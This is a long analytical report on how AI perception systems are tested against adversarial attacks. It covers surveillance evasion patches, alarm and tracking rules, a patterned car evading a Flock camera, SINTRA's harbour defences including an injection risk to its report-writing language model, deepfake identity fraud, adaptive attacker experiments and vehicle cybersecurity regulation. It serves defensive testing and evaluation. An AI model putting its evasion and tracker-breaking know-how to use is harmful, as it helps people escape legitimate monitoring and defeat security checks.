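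Yambay argues that it doesn't matter which part of a system stops an attack, as long as something does. That is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know whether today's attacks work. But a product that relies entirely on blocking the attack method has no other defense once a new method succeeds, so the argument is less reassuring about future attacks.

A laboratory could test the second defence by switching off the first, for example by disabling the detection of false cameras and then feeding the system fakes. The ISO draft allows this but adds points for the help the attacker received, so a successful attack may count only as a residual risk. A separate proposal, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, would set rules for testing deepfake detection itself. Such a test could show whether a product recognises a false face even when its other defences would have blocked that face.

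## How are surveillance systems tested against people and cars that try to hide?

People who attack a surveillance camera usually want to go undetected or to avoid being tracked from one camera to the next, whereas people who attack a bank's face check want to be mistaken for someone else. An automated camera system does several jobs in sequence, so whether an attack succeeds depends on more than the detector.

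| Stage | What the software does | What an attack has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a box around each person or car in a frame | Remove the box, move it or add false ones |
| Tracking | Links the boxes from frame to frame into one path per person | Break the path, or swap two people's paths |
| Recognition or re-identification | Matches a face, licence plate or general appearance with a stored record or another camera's picture | Prevent the match or cause a false one |
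| Alarm or record | Applies an alarm rule, or stores data for later searches | Stay below what the rule requires, or bury the operator in false alarms |

Most researchers attack the detector because the later stages depend on it. But a system may run several detectors, and a pattern that fools one can leave the others unaffected. The fashion company Cap_able tested its patterned clothes against YOLO, a family of general object detectors. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that NtechLab, a face-recognition vendor, then ran Cap_able's demonstration video through its software and found every face. NtechLab stood to benefit from that result, but it is plausible because the clothes left the face uncovered.

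The final stage may also happen long after the person has left. US police have searched stored footage for descriptions such as "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. Police could easily describe a loud computed pattern in such a search if the system had kept the picture.

### The cardboard patch of 2019

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé computed a patch about 40 cm square that a person could hold in front of their body. They believed they were the first to try this on people. Earlier attacks had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people differ in build, clothes and pose.

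The researchers had white-box access to the detector YOLOv2. They pasted the patch onto photographs of pedestrians from the public Inria collection, varying its size, angle and brightness. They then adjusted the patch to lower the detector's highest "objectness" score, its estimate that a box contains any object. They also tried lowering the score for the class "person", but this worked less well and tended to make the detector classify the person as something else. One patch that targeted both scores came to resemble a teddy bear.

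On the Inria test photographs, the detector found 26% of people with the best patch and 78% with the patch that targeted only the class score. With a control patch of random noise, it found 87%. Covering part of the body therefore accounts for about 13 points of the best patch's 74-percentage-point reduction in detection, and the computed pattern accounts for the rest.

The starting rate was 100% because the researchers used the detector's own results on the unpatched photographs as the correct answers, so anyone it had already missed didn't count. For these figures, they pasted the patch onto the photographs digitally. They also filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it worked "quite well" if held in the right position, but gave no rate. The patch worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

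Thys and colleagues describe their percentages as the share of alarms that the patch would prevent. That is true only if the system decides whether to raise an alarm from a single image of each person. A surveillance camera captures many images of each person, and how the system combines them can affect the number of alarms more than the patch does.

### How the alarm rule changes the result

Suppose a pattern hides its wearer in 90% of frames, and the wearer is in view for 100 frames, or ten seconds at ten frames a second. If the frames are independent, the chance that the detector never finds the person is

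0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027,

or about one in 38,000. If a single detection sets off the alarm, the pattern is almost useless.

Now suppose the alarm needs three detections in a row. Let q(n) be the chance that n frames contain no such run. A first run ending at frame n requires three detections, a miss just before them, and no run in the n − 4 frames before that. So

q(n) = q(n − 1) − 0.9 · 0.1³ · q(n − 4)

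q(0), q(1) and q(2) are 1, and q(3) is 0.999. Repeating the step gives q(100) ≈ 0.915, so the chance of an alarm is only about 8.5%. The table gives the chance of an alarm for other rules and weaker patterns. Its last row uses the result for the 2019 printed T-shirt, which hid its wearer in 57% of frames.

| Share of frames hidden | Alarm after one detection | Two in a row | Three in a row | Four in a row |
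|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 60% | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 97% | 47% | 12% |
| 57% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99% | 88% |

The same 90% pattern is useless against one system and very effective against another with the same detector. Under the three-in-a-row rule, a pattern that hides the wearer in 80% of frames instead of 90% makes an alarm more than five times as likely. The risk also grows with time, and after a minute in view, the wearer of the 90% pattern has a 42% chance of setting off the alarm.

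Operators have a good reason to require several detections before an alarm sounds, because this reduces false alarms, but it also makes it easier for an intruder to hide. Suppose a detector reports a person who isn't there in a random 1% of frames. If one detection is enough to trigger an alarm, 63% of empty 100-frame clips would cause a false one. If three in a row are required, only about one clip in 10,000 would.

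Frames in real video are not independent, which can hurt the attacker under the three-in-a-row rule. If a pattern fails whenever its wearer turns sideways, the ten failures in 100 frames may be consecutive, and the rule will then catch the person every time. With a one-detection rule, clustering helps the attacker because some visits will contain no failures. A tester therefore needs continuous video and the system's actual alarm rule, because an average rate over frames can't replace either.

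### Attacks on a person's track

A person can sometimes evade a surveillance system by hiding for less than a second at a time. Suppose a station's cameras raise an alarm when the same person has stayed on a platform for 60 seconds. The tracker drops a person after six missed frames in a row and gives them a new number when they reappear, which restarts the count. At ten frames a second, someone who disappears for six frames every 50 seconds never sets off the alarm. The detector still finds them in almost 99% of frames, so the attack would count as a failure in a test of the detector alone.

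This works only if the system can't link the old and new numbers to the same person. If it compares clothes or faces and rejoins the two paths, the loiterer has gained nothing. In their 2026 survey, Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that hiding in one frame may matter little if the system recovers the person's identity over time. They also warn that an attack can look modest frame by frame but be serious if it keeps corrupting identities.

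A typical tracker predicts where each known person should appear next and looks for a detection box nearby. An attacker can exploit this without removing any boxes. Patterns developed at SwRI, a research institute in Texas, can make a detector place a person or vehicle in the wrong location. If the box moves far enough, the tracker may start a new path or attach the box to somebody else. Some attacks in the survey switch identities, and others flood the system with false detections.

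A missed detection may suppress an alarm, while an identity switch may send guards after the wrong person. A useful test would therefore report how often the number assigned to a person changes, how long the longest unbroken path lasts, and how much of that path belongs to the right person. Dela Cruz and colleagues list identity-level measures among the field's gaps.

The same problem grows with several cameras, because each sees the wearer from a different side and distance, and the pattern may work on one but fail on the next. To follow the person between cameras, the system has to recognise them by their appearance. A bold pattern could make that easier, because few other people are wearing it. A test that ends when one camera loses the person would not measure this effect.

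### Visible and thermal cameras together

Many night-time systems combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. According to Dela Cruz and colleagues, a result for the ordinary camera alone can overstate or understate the risk, depending on how the system combines the two.

In the earlier example, adding a second camera can make an alarm more or less likely, depending on how the system combines detections. Suppose the clothing hides its wearer from each camera in 90% of frames, and the two cameras fail independently. If a detection by either camera counts, the system finds the person in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of frames. The chance of an alarm, which takes three detections in a row within 100 frames, rises from 8.5% with one camera to 43%. If both cameras must agree, the system finds the person in only 1% of frames, and the chance of an alarm falls to about 0.01%.

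The assumption that the two cameras fail independently is again doubtful, since a fold in the fabric or a turn of the body may affect both. The 2026 tests of clothing designed to evade visible and thermal cameras can show whether failures coincide because both cameras recorded at the same time, whereas testing each camera in a separate session would not.

The survey describes clothing with a heat pattern that the wearer can switch on when needed, so that it looks ordinary the rest of the time. A test run only with the pattern off would miss the attack. If the wearer switches it on while being tracked and vanishes in the middle of an open yard, their recorded path breaks off. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating such breaks as a warning sign and checking whether the visible and thermal images disagree. Both checks would need to be tested for false alarms, since a path can also break when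 someone walks behind a pillar, for example.

### The patterned Toyota and the Flock camera

In August 2026, a test of roadside cameras from the company Flock Safety attracted wide attention. The cameras capture billions of licence plates every month, along with cars' makes, models, colours and alterations, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). Police across the United States use the cameras and can see from the records where a driver has been.

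Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, runs a project called noRecognition that computes patterns to confuse surveillance systems. He and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," he said afterwards, as TechSpot reports. Cluley (2026) wrote in *An "invisible" car?* that the patterns "can successfully prevent surveillance cameras from detecting vehicles". These statements rest on several kinds of test, which support different conclusions.

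| What the pattern faced | Reported result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models in software | Patterns defeated all 11 | Whether the detectors in real products react the same way |
| A person detector from a commercial camera, run in simulation | Clothing escaped detection in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%) | Printed fabric, real cameras and cars |
| A real Flock camera | No trigger once the wrap covered the car's body and windows | How often it works, and whether a plain wrap would do the same |
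| Flock's deployed service | None | Alerts, searches and other cameras along the route |

Swearingen says he has run about 31 million tests. His software tries a pattern on a detector, changes it if the detector still finds the object, and tries again. Most of the tests are therefore steps in a search, and their number reflects how much effort went into finding the patterns rather than how well they work.

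Price writes in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)* that he uses the same model architectures as products from Clearview AI, Axon and Palantir. An architecture is a model's layout. Models with the same layout can behave differently after training on different pictures, so his models are still surrogates for those products.

hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a secondhand summary of Swearingen's research, describes a stronger test that directly used a person detector taken from the software of a deployed commercial camera. This removes the transfer problem for that camera, but the 61.7% figure comes from simulated clothing. The summary's results are poor evidence for a car wrap because they concern clothing, and the 11 models it covers detect people, detect faces or recognise faces.

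The clothing tests do have a good control. Each pattern competes with a solid black garment that covers the same area, and the score is the difference between the two:

gain = share hidden with the pattern − share hidden with the black garment

hamradio.my doesn't give the black garment's result for the camera's detector, so it is unclear how much of the 61.7% is due to the pattern. If black clothing hid the person in 10% of trials and patterned clothing did so in 65%, for example, the pattern's gain would be 55 percentage points.

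The fullest account of the car test, which used a real camera, is Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras*, based on Donut Media's video. Without the wrap, the camera detected the Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a photograph only when confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern had to reduce confidence below that threshold.

With only the body of the car wrapped, the camera still detected it, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Still, defeating real hardware is more than most published patterns have achieved.

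The test doesn't show whether the wrap worked because of its pattern or because it covered the body and windows. Windows help a detector recognise a car, so a plain grey sheet over the same areas might have worked too. Carscoops doesn't mention a test with a plain wrap or say how many passes were made. The result also depends on the 75% threshold. If Flock lowered it to 60%, a wrap that brought the camera's confidence down to 70% would stop working, but there would be more false triggers.

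None of these accounts covers the deployed service beyond the camera, such as whether a police search would have found the car. Neither Carscoops nor TechSpot includes a reply from Flock. Even a good wrap would have to work at every camera the car passes. If it has an independent 90% chance of defeating each camera, the chance of passing ten cameras without a record is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

One record may be enough to find the car, because the wrap is so conspicuous. Schneier's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* quotes a 2024 company presentation on a "Vehicle Fingerprint" that lets police search by decals, bumper stickers and roof racks without a full plate number. A car wrapped in a computed pattern could be much easier to find this way than an ordinary Yaris.

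Independent testers would have trouble settling these questions because Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't prepare for them. He also has a commercial interest, as his crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing had raised more than $130,000 when he appeared on Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* in August. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing.

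Cox (2026), in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*, reports that hackers took down a Flock camera in September and made a near-complete copy of its data. If the copy includes a working detector, researchers or attackers could compute patterns directly on Flock's model. Testing the cameras only against black-box attackers would then underestimate what attackers could know, at least until the company changed the model.

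### SINTRA's plans for airports and harbours

Institutions that run cameras have so far published more designs for defences than results showing which ones work. SINTRA, a European research project, develops AI monitoring for airports, harbours and other sites. SINTRA's *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026) covers attacks on its systems in detail but includes no attack trials or success rates. It is useful to testers because it states the alarm rules, which most attack studies leave out.

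SINTRA's video systems don't raise an alarm from one frame. A tracker called ByteTrack follows each person or object, and a separate rule applies to each kind of event:

- For a fall, the software checks the angle of the torso, the speed of the hips and the height of the head above the ankles over a sliding window. The signs must persist for a minimum time.
- For abandoned luggage, it links each bag to an owner and waits until the two have been apart for long enough.
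- For fire and smoke, it requires detections in at least N of the last M frames, which filters out brief reflections.

The report concludes that these rules force an attacker to keep up a physical attack over many frames. This is true of false alarms, because one doctored frame can no longer set off the fire alarm. But the rules can have the opposite effect for an intruder who wants to hide, as the three-in-a-row example showed. A printed garment is present in every frame anyway, so its wearer can keep up the attack without extra effort.

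The luggage rule also depends on keeping track of who owns each bag. If the tracker gives the owner a new number while they stand beside their bag, the software might report the bag as abandoned. If it assigns the bag to a passer-by who stays nearby, it might miss a real abandonment. A test that only counts detected bags and people would not reveal either error.

At the port of Kemi in Finland, SINTRA combines microphones, sensors for vibration and approach, and two cameras that view the same fence from different sides. The software places all detections on a common map of the ground and merges those that seem to belong to the same event. It relies mainly on position and compares appearance only in unclear cases. This is sensible because a patterned jacket can change how someone looks to the software but not where they are standing.

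According to the report, the second camera or another sensor should catch an intruder who fools the first camera. That holds if one sensor can raise the alarm alone. But the report also proposes treating a camera detection as suspicious when the radar and vibration sensors detect nothing. If an intruder avoids shaking the fence, the system might then treat a correct detection as a suspected malfunction. Testers could measure this by having people approach the fence with and without patterned clothing, and switching off the other sensors one at a time.

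Another proposed defence may help the attacker. When the software detects suspicious data, it would automatically raise the confidence required for an alert. This would reduce false alarms, but it would make an intruder whose pattern has already lowered the detector's confidence even harder to detect. An attacker could also trigger the change deliberately before someone else enters. SINTRA recommends testing with attackers who adapt to the defences, and this rule would be a good one to test first.

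### Frozen cameras and replayed video

An intruder can also evade detection by attacking the video feed. If a guard's screen and the detection software receive a recording of an empty yard, the intruder can stay hidden without a patterned jacket. SINTRA's report lists frozen pictures, replayed sensor signals and altered device software among the threats to its harbour system.

It proposes giving each sensor a trust score. If a camera's picture freezes or its calibration drifts, the score falls, and the system isolates or ignores the data. This keeps false data out of the reports, but the system also loses that camera's view, which may be all the intruder wanted. The defence works only if losing a camera raises a separate alarm or sends a guard to look.

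A test of the trust score would need to vary how obvious the attack is. A frozen picture is easy to detect because live video contains camera noise even when nothing in the scene moves. A replay of the same camera's footage from the same hour on the previous day would be much harder to detect from the picture alone, because its noise, light and calibration are normal. A vibration alarm at a fence that looks empty on video might reveal the replay. Testers could measure the share of replays the system detects, how long detection takes, and how often the system wrongly isolates a healthy camera in snow or fog.

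SINTRA also compares camera footage with the site's digital records. If a truck leaves a sector of the harbour and the log contains no authorisation, the system raises an alert. A thief can defeat this check by forging the log entry, unless another rule flags the movement. Hiding the truck from the tracker also works, because the system then has no movement to compare with the log. Tests therefore need to include both kinds of attack, including a trial in which the truck carries a pattern to hide it from the tracker and the log is genuine.

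The harbour system also uses a language model to write incident reports for the guards, which gives attackers another target. The report warns that an attacker could place a sight or sound in the scene that works as an instruction to the model. As a defence, SINTRA limits each incident report to a fixed format and links every statement to a time-stamped detection and a clip of the original evidence. A guard can then check the statement against the clip, provided the clip is genuine.

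## How do simulated attackers differ from real ones?

A tester decides in advance what a simulated attacker wants, knows and may try, whereas real attackers choose their own goals and can use any method that works. The table compares the attackers in most of the tests described so far with those in documented cases.

| | Simulated attackers | Real attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cause an error chosen beforehand | Get money, stop a car or leave no record |
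| Knowledge | Often the whole AI model | Usually only whether an attempt worked |
| Budget | Computing time and a set number of attempts | Money, equipment and labour, plus the risk of arrest |
| Method | One or a few from the test plan | The cheapest that works, often several together |
| Patience | Stop when the test ends | May continue for months or switch to an easier target |
| Response to defences | Usually none | Try something else |

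### Fraud with false faces

In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates in their names. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he used deepfake software during live video checks and a custom lighting rig to imitate the security features on forged documents. He hid his location with VPNs and had more than 320 phone lines, many in other people's names, on 24 devices. The scheme was exposed when the deepfake software glitched and briefly showed his real face.

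Face-changing software usually bypasses the camera and feeds altered video directly into the system, while a forged document under special lighting is a physical fake shown to the camera. In the case SC Media reported, the suspect probably combined an injected face with a staged document in one session, though the article doesn't say how the video entered the check. Laboratories test injected and physical fakes under separate standards, so a product could pass both tests without being tested against the two together.

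The number of attempts also matters. With 38 attempts on 30 people, he must have impersonated at least 22 of them only once, so a limit of three attempts per person would have barely affected him. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, he would have had an 86% chance of getting at least one certificate.

In a test, the attack ends when the system accepts the false face, but for a real criminal that can be only the first step. A man used edited photographs of real people to open 47 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO over several months, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto’s van slachtoffers* (2026). Some of the accounts were used for helpdesk fraud, in which criminals pose as bank staff. In June 2026, a court in Amsterdam sentenced the man to two and a half years in prison.

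Some of the largest deepfake thefts target people instead of biometric checks. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a US case in which the accused allegedly imitated executives and lawyers with fake voices and video. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that fraudsters took €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram by AI impersonation. A better liveness check does little to stop a criminal who can persuade an employee or customer to send the money.

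### Protests and demonstrations

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco protested against driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which left the cars stationary with their hazard lights on. The cars were being cautious in refusing to drive with an unexpected object on the bonnet, so the activists didn't need to fool a detector. A test that counts only detection errors would miss this attack.

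Some opponents of surveillance have also used simple methods, such as vandalising Flock's licence-plate cameras, which defeats any detector and requires no computed pattern. The patterned Toyota that drove past a Flock camera was different, because the pattern's makers wanted to demonstrate a weakness.

Lists of "real-world" attacks often mix demonstrations with crimes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One of its categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes against production systems. Such a demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but may not show who would want to carry it out.

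None of the crimes and protests above involved a confirmed computed patch. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for similar cases in the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" gave two results and "adversarial machine learning" gave six. In a conference talk the following year, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no incident caused by adversarial examples, inputs an attacker has altered to make a model err.

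That search is now more than four years old, and it could only find incidents that someone had recognised as attacks and described using its keywords. A driver whose car ignores a stop sign may blame the car, and a guard has no reason to report an intruder the system never detected. If each malicious use of a patch had a 1% chance of being publicly reported, there would still be a 5% chance of no reports after 298 attacks.

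Identity fraud produces more reports, but they use terms inconsistently. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) describes a taxonomy that researchers at the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo published to give the industry common terms for selfie fraud. "Deepfake" can mean an edited photograph, a video on a screen or an injected live stream, and each requires a different test.

### Too much knowledge, too little freedom

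A white-box test gives the attacker access that few outsiders have. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spammer on Facebook, who has to get past checks for automated behaviour, then fake or stolen accounts, then unusual activity, and finally forbidden content. The spammer usually can't tell which check stopped them, and the response may come late or differ between identical attempts.

Research papers seldom reproduce such conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real AI systems. Only three gave the cost of an attack in money, and none counted human labour.

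Researchers usually estimate an attacker's effort by counting queries, the inputs the attacker sends to the system. A 2021 competition shows why this can mislead. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, so that they evaded seven detectors. Four teams fully succeeded and were ranked by how few queries they used. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. But the third-placed team was one person who finished on day 12, while the winners were two people who finished on day 42. The winners had waited to see how their rivals did, so the 42 days overstate their work, but the query count doesn't measure it either.

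A test can also make the attacker too weak by allowing only one method. Suppose a computed pattern on a pair of glasses fools a face check in 30% of white-box trials but in only 3% of attempts by an outsider. The white-box result overstates the outsider's chance with that method tenfold. But the outsider could also inject a video or bribe an employee to approve the account. If each of these has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one of the three methods works is

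1 − 0.97 · 0.90 · 0.90 ≈ 21%.

The two errors partly cancel out here only because of the chosen numbers. With a more helpful employee, the real risk would be far above the white-box result. Testing the glasses alone can't show which error is larger, and most test plans leave out the employee.

A tester can also fail with little consequence, since they can print another patch or restart the simulator. The Spanish suspect's software had to work every time he appeared on camera, because a single glitch could identify him. A defence that stops only some attempts may therefore deter criminals if it also records evidence, but a success rate alone doesn't measure that deterrent effect.

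### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many computed attacks rely on the target model's gradient, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom use it. To check, they examined web pages that a security company's commercial phishing detector, which analyses pictures of pages, had trouble classifying.

The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of them, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. These pages used simple tricks:

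| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Four other tricks, all counts together | 27 |

The last row includes repeated forms and patterned backgrounds. The counts add up to 147, so the attackers averaged about one and a half tricks per page. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades, and none requires access to the detector.

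The economic argument behind the finding is that attackers have no reason to pay for an elaborate method while a cheap one works. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a related point from Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. He said that the expense for a criminal lies in "the engineering part of building a tool" that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, rather than in computing the adversarial example.

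The phishing evidence is incomplete, however, because the researchers looked only at pages that left the detector uncertain. A very good computed attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the researchers would not have examined it. They also acknowledge they can't prove how an attacker made a given page. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, but cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others instead of new evidence.

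Phishing is a poor model for some physical attacks. A phisher can blur a logo for free and try again in minutes. Someone who wants a car to detect a false speed limit could put up an ordinary counterfeit sign, but hiding a person from a detector while keeping them visible to people may require a specially computed pattern.

Defenders of worst-case tests reply that today's attackers are a poor guide to future ones, because tools spread and costs fall. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz ask separately whether others can reproduce a published attack and whether a malicious person could apply it under real conditions. Research code is often incomplete or poorly documented, which currently slows attackers down. But one person can fix the code for everyone else, and someone who buys clothing with an adversarial pattern doesn't need to know how to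 compute it. Many real attackers could therefore use computed patterns even if very few compute gradients themselves.

An attacker may not need the gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best one, which is much the same strategy as a gradient attack. This usually takes more attempts, so its success depends mainly on how many attempts the attacker can make.

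Forecasts of falling costs can also be wrong. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoned training data by 2022, but Apruzzese and colleagues found little sign of this. Evidence about current attackers is the better guide to what a company should fix first. Worst-case tests matter more for products that are hard to change later. A car may keep the same camera for 15 years, while a bank can update its face check within days.

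### When attacker and defence both adapt

A defence can do well in a test simply because the attacker never reacts to it. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters by letting an attacker and a defence learn from each other's behaviour. The experiments used image classifiers, which name the object in a picture.

The attacker sees only the label the classifier gives each picture. They start with a picture that already has the label they want, such as "ship", and change it step by step to look like another picture, such as a dog, while keeping the "ship" label. In the main experiment, the two pictures started an average of 20 units apart. An attack succeeded if it reduced the distance to 3 units or less within 5,000 queries.

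The defence uses the similarity between successive queries. A second model turns each picture into a point, placing similar pictures close together. If a new point lies within a set radius of the last query that the defence judged hostile, the classifier gives its second choice instead of its first. The attacker gets no warning and may continue in the wrong direction.

Both sides can adapt through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The adaptive attacker adjusts settings such as the step size. Against stronger defences, it also transforms the pictures so that successive queries look less alike. The adaptive defence adjusts the radius. The researchers ran 100 test attacks in each condition with two published methods, BAGS and HSJA. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs.

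| Attacker | Defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | None | 5% | 100% |
| Adaptive | None | 100% | 100% |
| Default settings | Fixed | 0% | 7% |
| Adaptive | Fixed | 93% | 85% |
| Default settings | Adaptive | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Adaptive | Adaptive, best result for the attacker | 5% | 23% |
| Adaptive | Adaptive, best result for the defence | 0% | 1% |

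The fixed defence seems to stop 93 of every 100 HSJA attacks run with default settings, but it stops only 15 once the attacker adapts. The BAGS result is even more misleading, because BAGS hardly worked at its default settings even without a defence. A tester who saw a 0% attack success rate would credit the defence for a result that was mostly due to a badly adjusted attack.

Training a defence against one adaptive attacker doesn't prepare it for all others. One version of the defence stopped every HSJA attack by the attacker it had trained against, but half of the HSJA attacks succeeded when they used OARS, another team's method for adapting attacks. Retraining the defence against OARS cut that to 5%. Developers choose a defence because it stops the attacks they know, so testing it on those same attacks overstates how well it works. The lidar measurements showed the same problem in hardware,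 when a newer flooding attack defeated the pulse fingerprints that had stopped an older one.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also answer the argument about gradients, writing that "real attackers will compute gradients after all". Their adaptive attacker computes a gradient to improve its own strategy, which requires no access to the target model. Apruzzese and colleagues were mainly discussing gradients of the target model, so both claims can be true.

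The experiment included no cameras, printed patterns or vehicles, and its budget of 5,000 queries is generous for a physical attack. Driving past a roadside camera that many times would be impractical, and the driver wouldn't learn straight away whether the camera had recorded the car. A remote face check is more exposed because it gives an answer each time. At 23 seconds per check, the time one active system took in the US government's 2025 test, 5,000 attempts would take about 32 hours. Spread over 320 phone lines, that is about 16 attempts per line. Because an attacker could spread queries this way, the defence in the experiment ignores who sent a query and compares only the pictures.

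It would still fail to notice an attacker who practises on a stolen copy of the detector and approaches the real system only once.

### Do AI agents make the simulated attacker stronger?

The adaptive attacker in the experiment can adjust the settings its designers gave it, but it can't invent a new method. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe automating the invention of new methods as a formidable challenge. AI agents that write and run their own code might attempt it by reading about a defence, proposing a way around it and testing the idea in a simulator.

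There is little evidence yet of how much AI agents would add to physical or sensor attacks. In the 2025 and 2026 tests described so far, AI has had narrower roles, such as choosing which simulated vehicle should behave dangerously in MetAdv. None of these tests compared a team using an AI agent with a similar team without one.

The effect of agents will probably differ between kinds of attack. Agents could repair incomplete research code and build the tools that Berlin considers the expensive part. An injection attack consists almost entirely of such work. An agent could also speed up the design of a printed patch or a laser attack on a moving lidar, but someone would still have to print the patch or aim the laser. A pattern that works in the simulator might also fail outdoors. A fair comparison would give both teams the same time and money and count only the attacks that work on real hardware.

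## What do regulators ask for, and what does a passed test prove?

In many countries, car makers must test a new model's protection against cyber-attacks before selling it. From December 2027, the EU will also require makers of some AI systems to protect them against adversarial examples where appropriate, although this duty won't apply directly to cars. Neither rule sets a limit on how often an attack may succeed, so what a pass proves depends on the attacks and conditions the testers chose.

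### UN Regulation 155 and the maker's own tests

The vehicle rules come from UNECE, a UN commission whose regulations the EU, the UK, Japan and other countries apply. The United States doesn't apply them. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), approval works as follows:

1. The maker shows that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning processes for finding, testing and monitoring risks throughout a vehicle's life. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years.
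2. The maker assesses the risks to the particular model. It must consider every threat on the regulation's list and "any other relevant risk".
3. The maker adds protections and carries out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of them.
4. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks the documents and tests a real vehicle. It tests only a sample of the risks and concentrates on those that the risk assessment rated high.
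5. After approval, the maker reports at least once a year on new attacks and confirms that its protections still work.

The list of threats includes forged V2X messages, false satellite signals, Sybil attacks and interference with sensors, but it doesn't mention AI or adversarial examples. Its example of sensor manipulation is using a magnet to disturb a gearbox sensor.

A patterned stop sign fits this scheme poorly. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign doesn't alter any of them. A maker could argue that the sign is outside the rules, while an authority could reply that it is another relevant risk. The listed protection against manipulated hardware is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which doesn't help against a sticker or a roadside laser. If the listed protection isn't enough, the maker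 must find another, but only for risks it has identified.

Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade magazine, describes the regulation as setting goals rather than providing a checklist. Each national authority decides the minimum performance it will accept. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), for example, published its own criteria for audits and vehicle tests. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a carmaker could benefit from choosing a lenient authority. To limit this, UNECE requires authorities to share their methods at least 14 days before first using them, and a UN working party can impose a common interpretation if the authorities disagree.

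Only vehicle makers can obtain this approval, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency. A company that supplies a camera or a sign-reading model can't get its product approved separately. The car maker has to manage the supplier's risks, even though it may know little about how the supplier's model works.

### How ISO/SAE 21434 turns a threat into a test

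ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the main international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Regulation 155 doesn't require makers to follow it and mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. The standard gives makers a method for working from a threat to a test. For a patterned stop sign, the steps could look like this:

1. **Damage:** The car fails to recognise the sign and enters a junction without stopping. Engineers rate the consequences for safety, money, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe.
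2. **Threat:** Someone attaches a computed pattern to the sign.
3. **Feasibility:** Engineers work out the steps of the attack and rate how hard it is. They can use the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes, much like the points system for injection attacks.
4. **Risk:** They combine damage and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
5. **Treatment:** They avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. If they choose to reduce it, they set a security goal, derive technical requirements from it and test whether the car meets them.

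The feasibility rating can determine whether anyone tests the attack. Based on the earlier tests on commercial cars, an engineer might rate hiding a sign as difficult and faking one as easy, so a careful assessor would treat them as separate threats.

The standard describes several kinds of testing, including penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. But neither the standard nor Regulation 155 sets a pass mark for attacks on AI perception, such as the maximum share of approaches on which a car may miss a patterned sign.

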